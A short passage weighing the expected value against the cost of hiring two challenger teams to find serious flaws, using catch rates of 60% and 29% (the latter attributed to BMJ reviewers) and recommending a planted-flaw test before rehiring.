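Whether the scheme is worth its cost depends mainly on how good the challengers are at finding serious flaws. In the opening example, exposing a serious (Grade A) flaw was worth $5 million to the public, and one case in six contains such a flaw. If each team catches 60% of these flaws, the two teams together catch between 60% and 84%, depending on how much their findings overlap. Ignoring lesser flaws and anything the public finds, the search is then worth between $500,000 and $700,000, and costs about $440,000 on average including bounties.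 If each team catches only 29%, the rate for BMJ reviewers on their first test paper, the search is worth between $240,000 and $410,000 and costs about $425,000. The accounts would look the same in most years at either catch rate, so the organiser should wait for the results of the planted-flaw test before hiring the same teams again.
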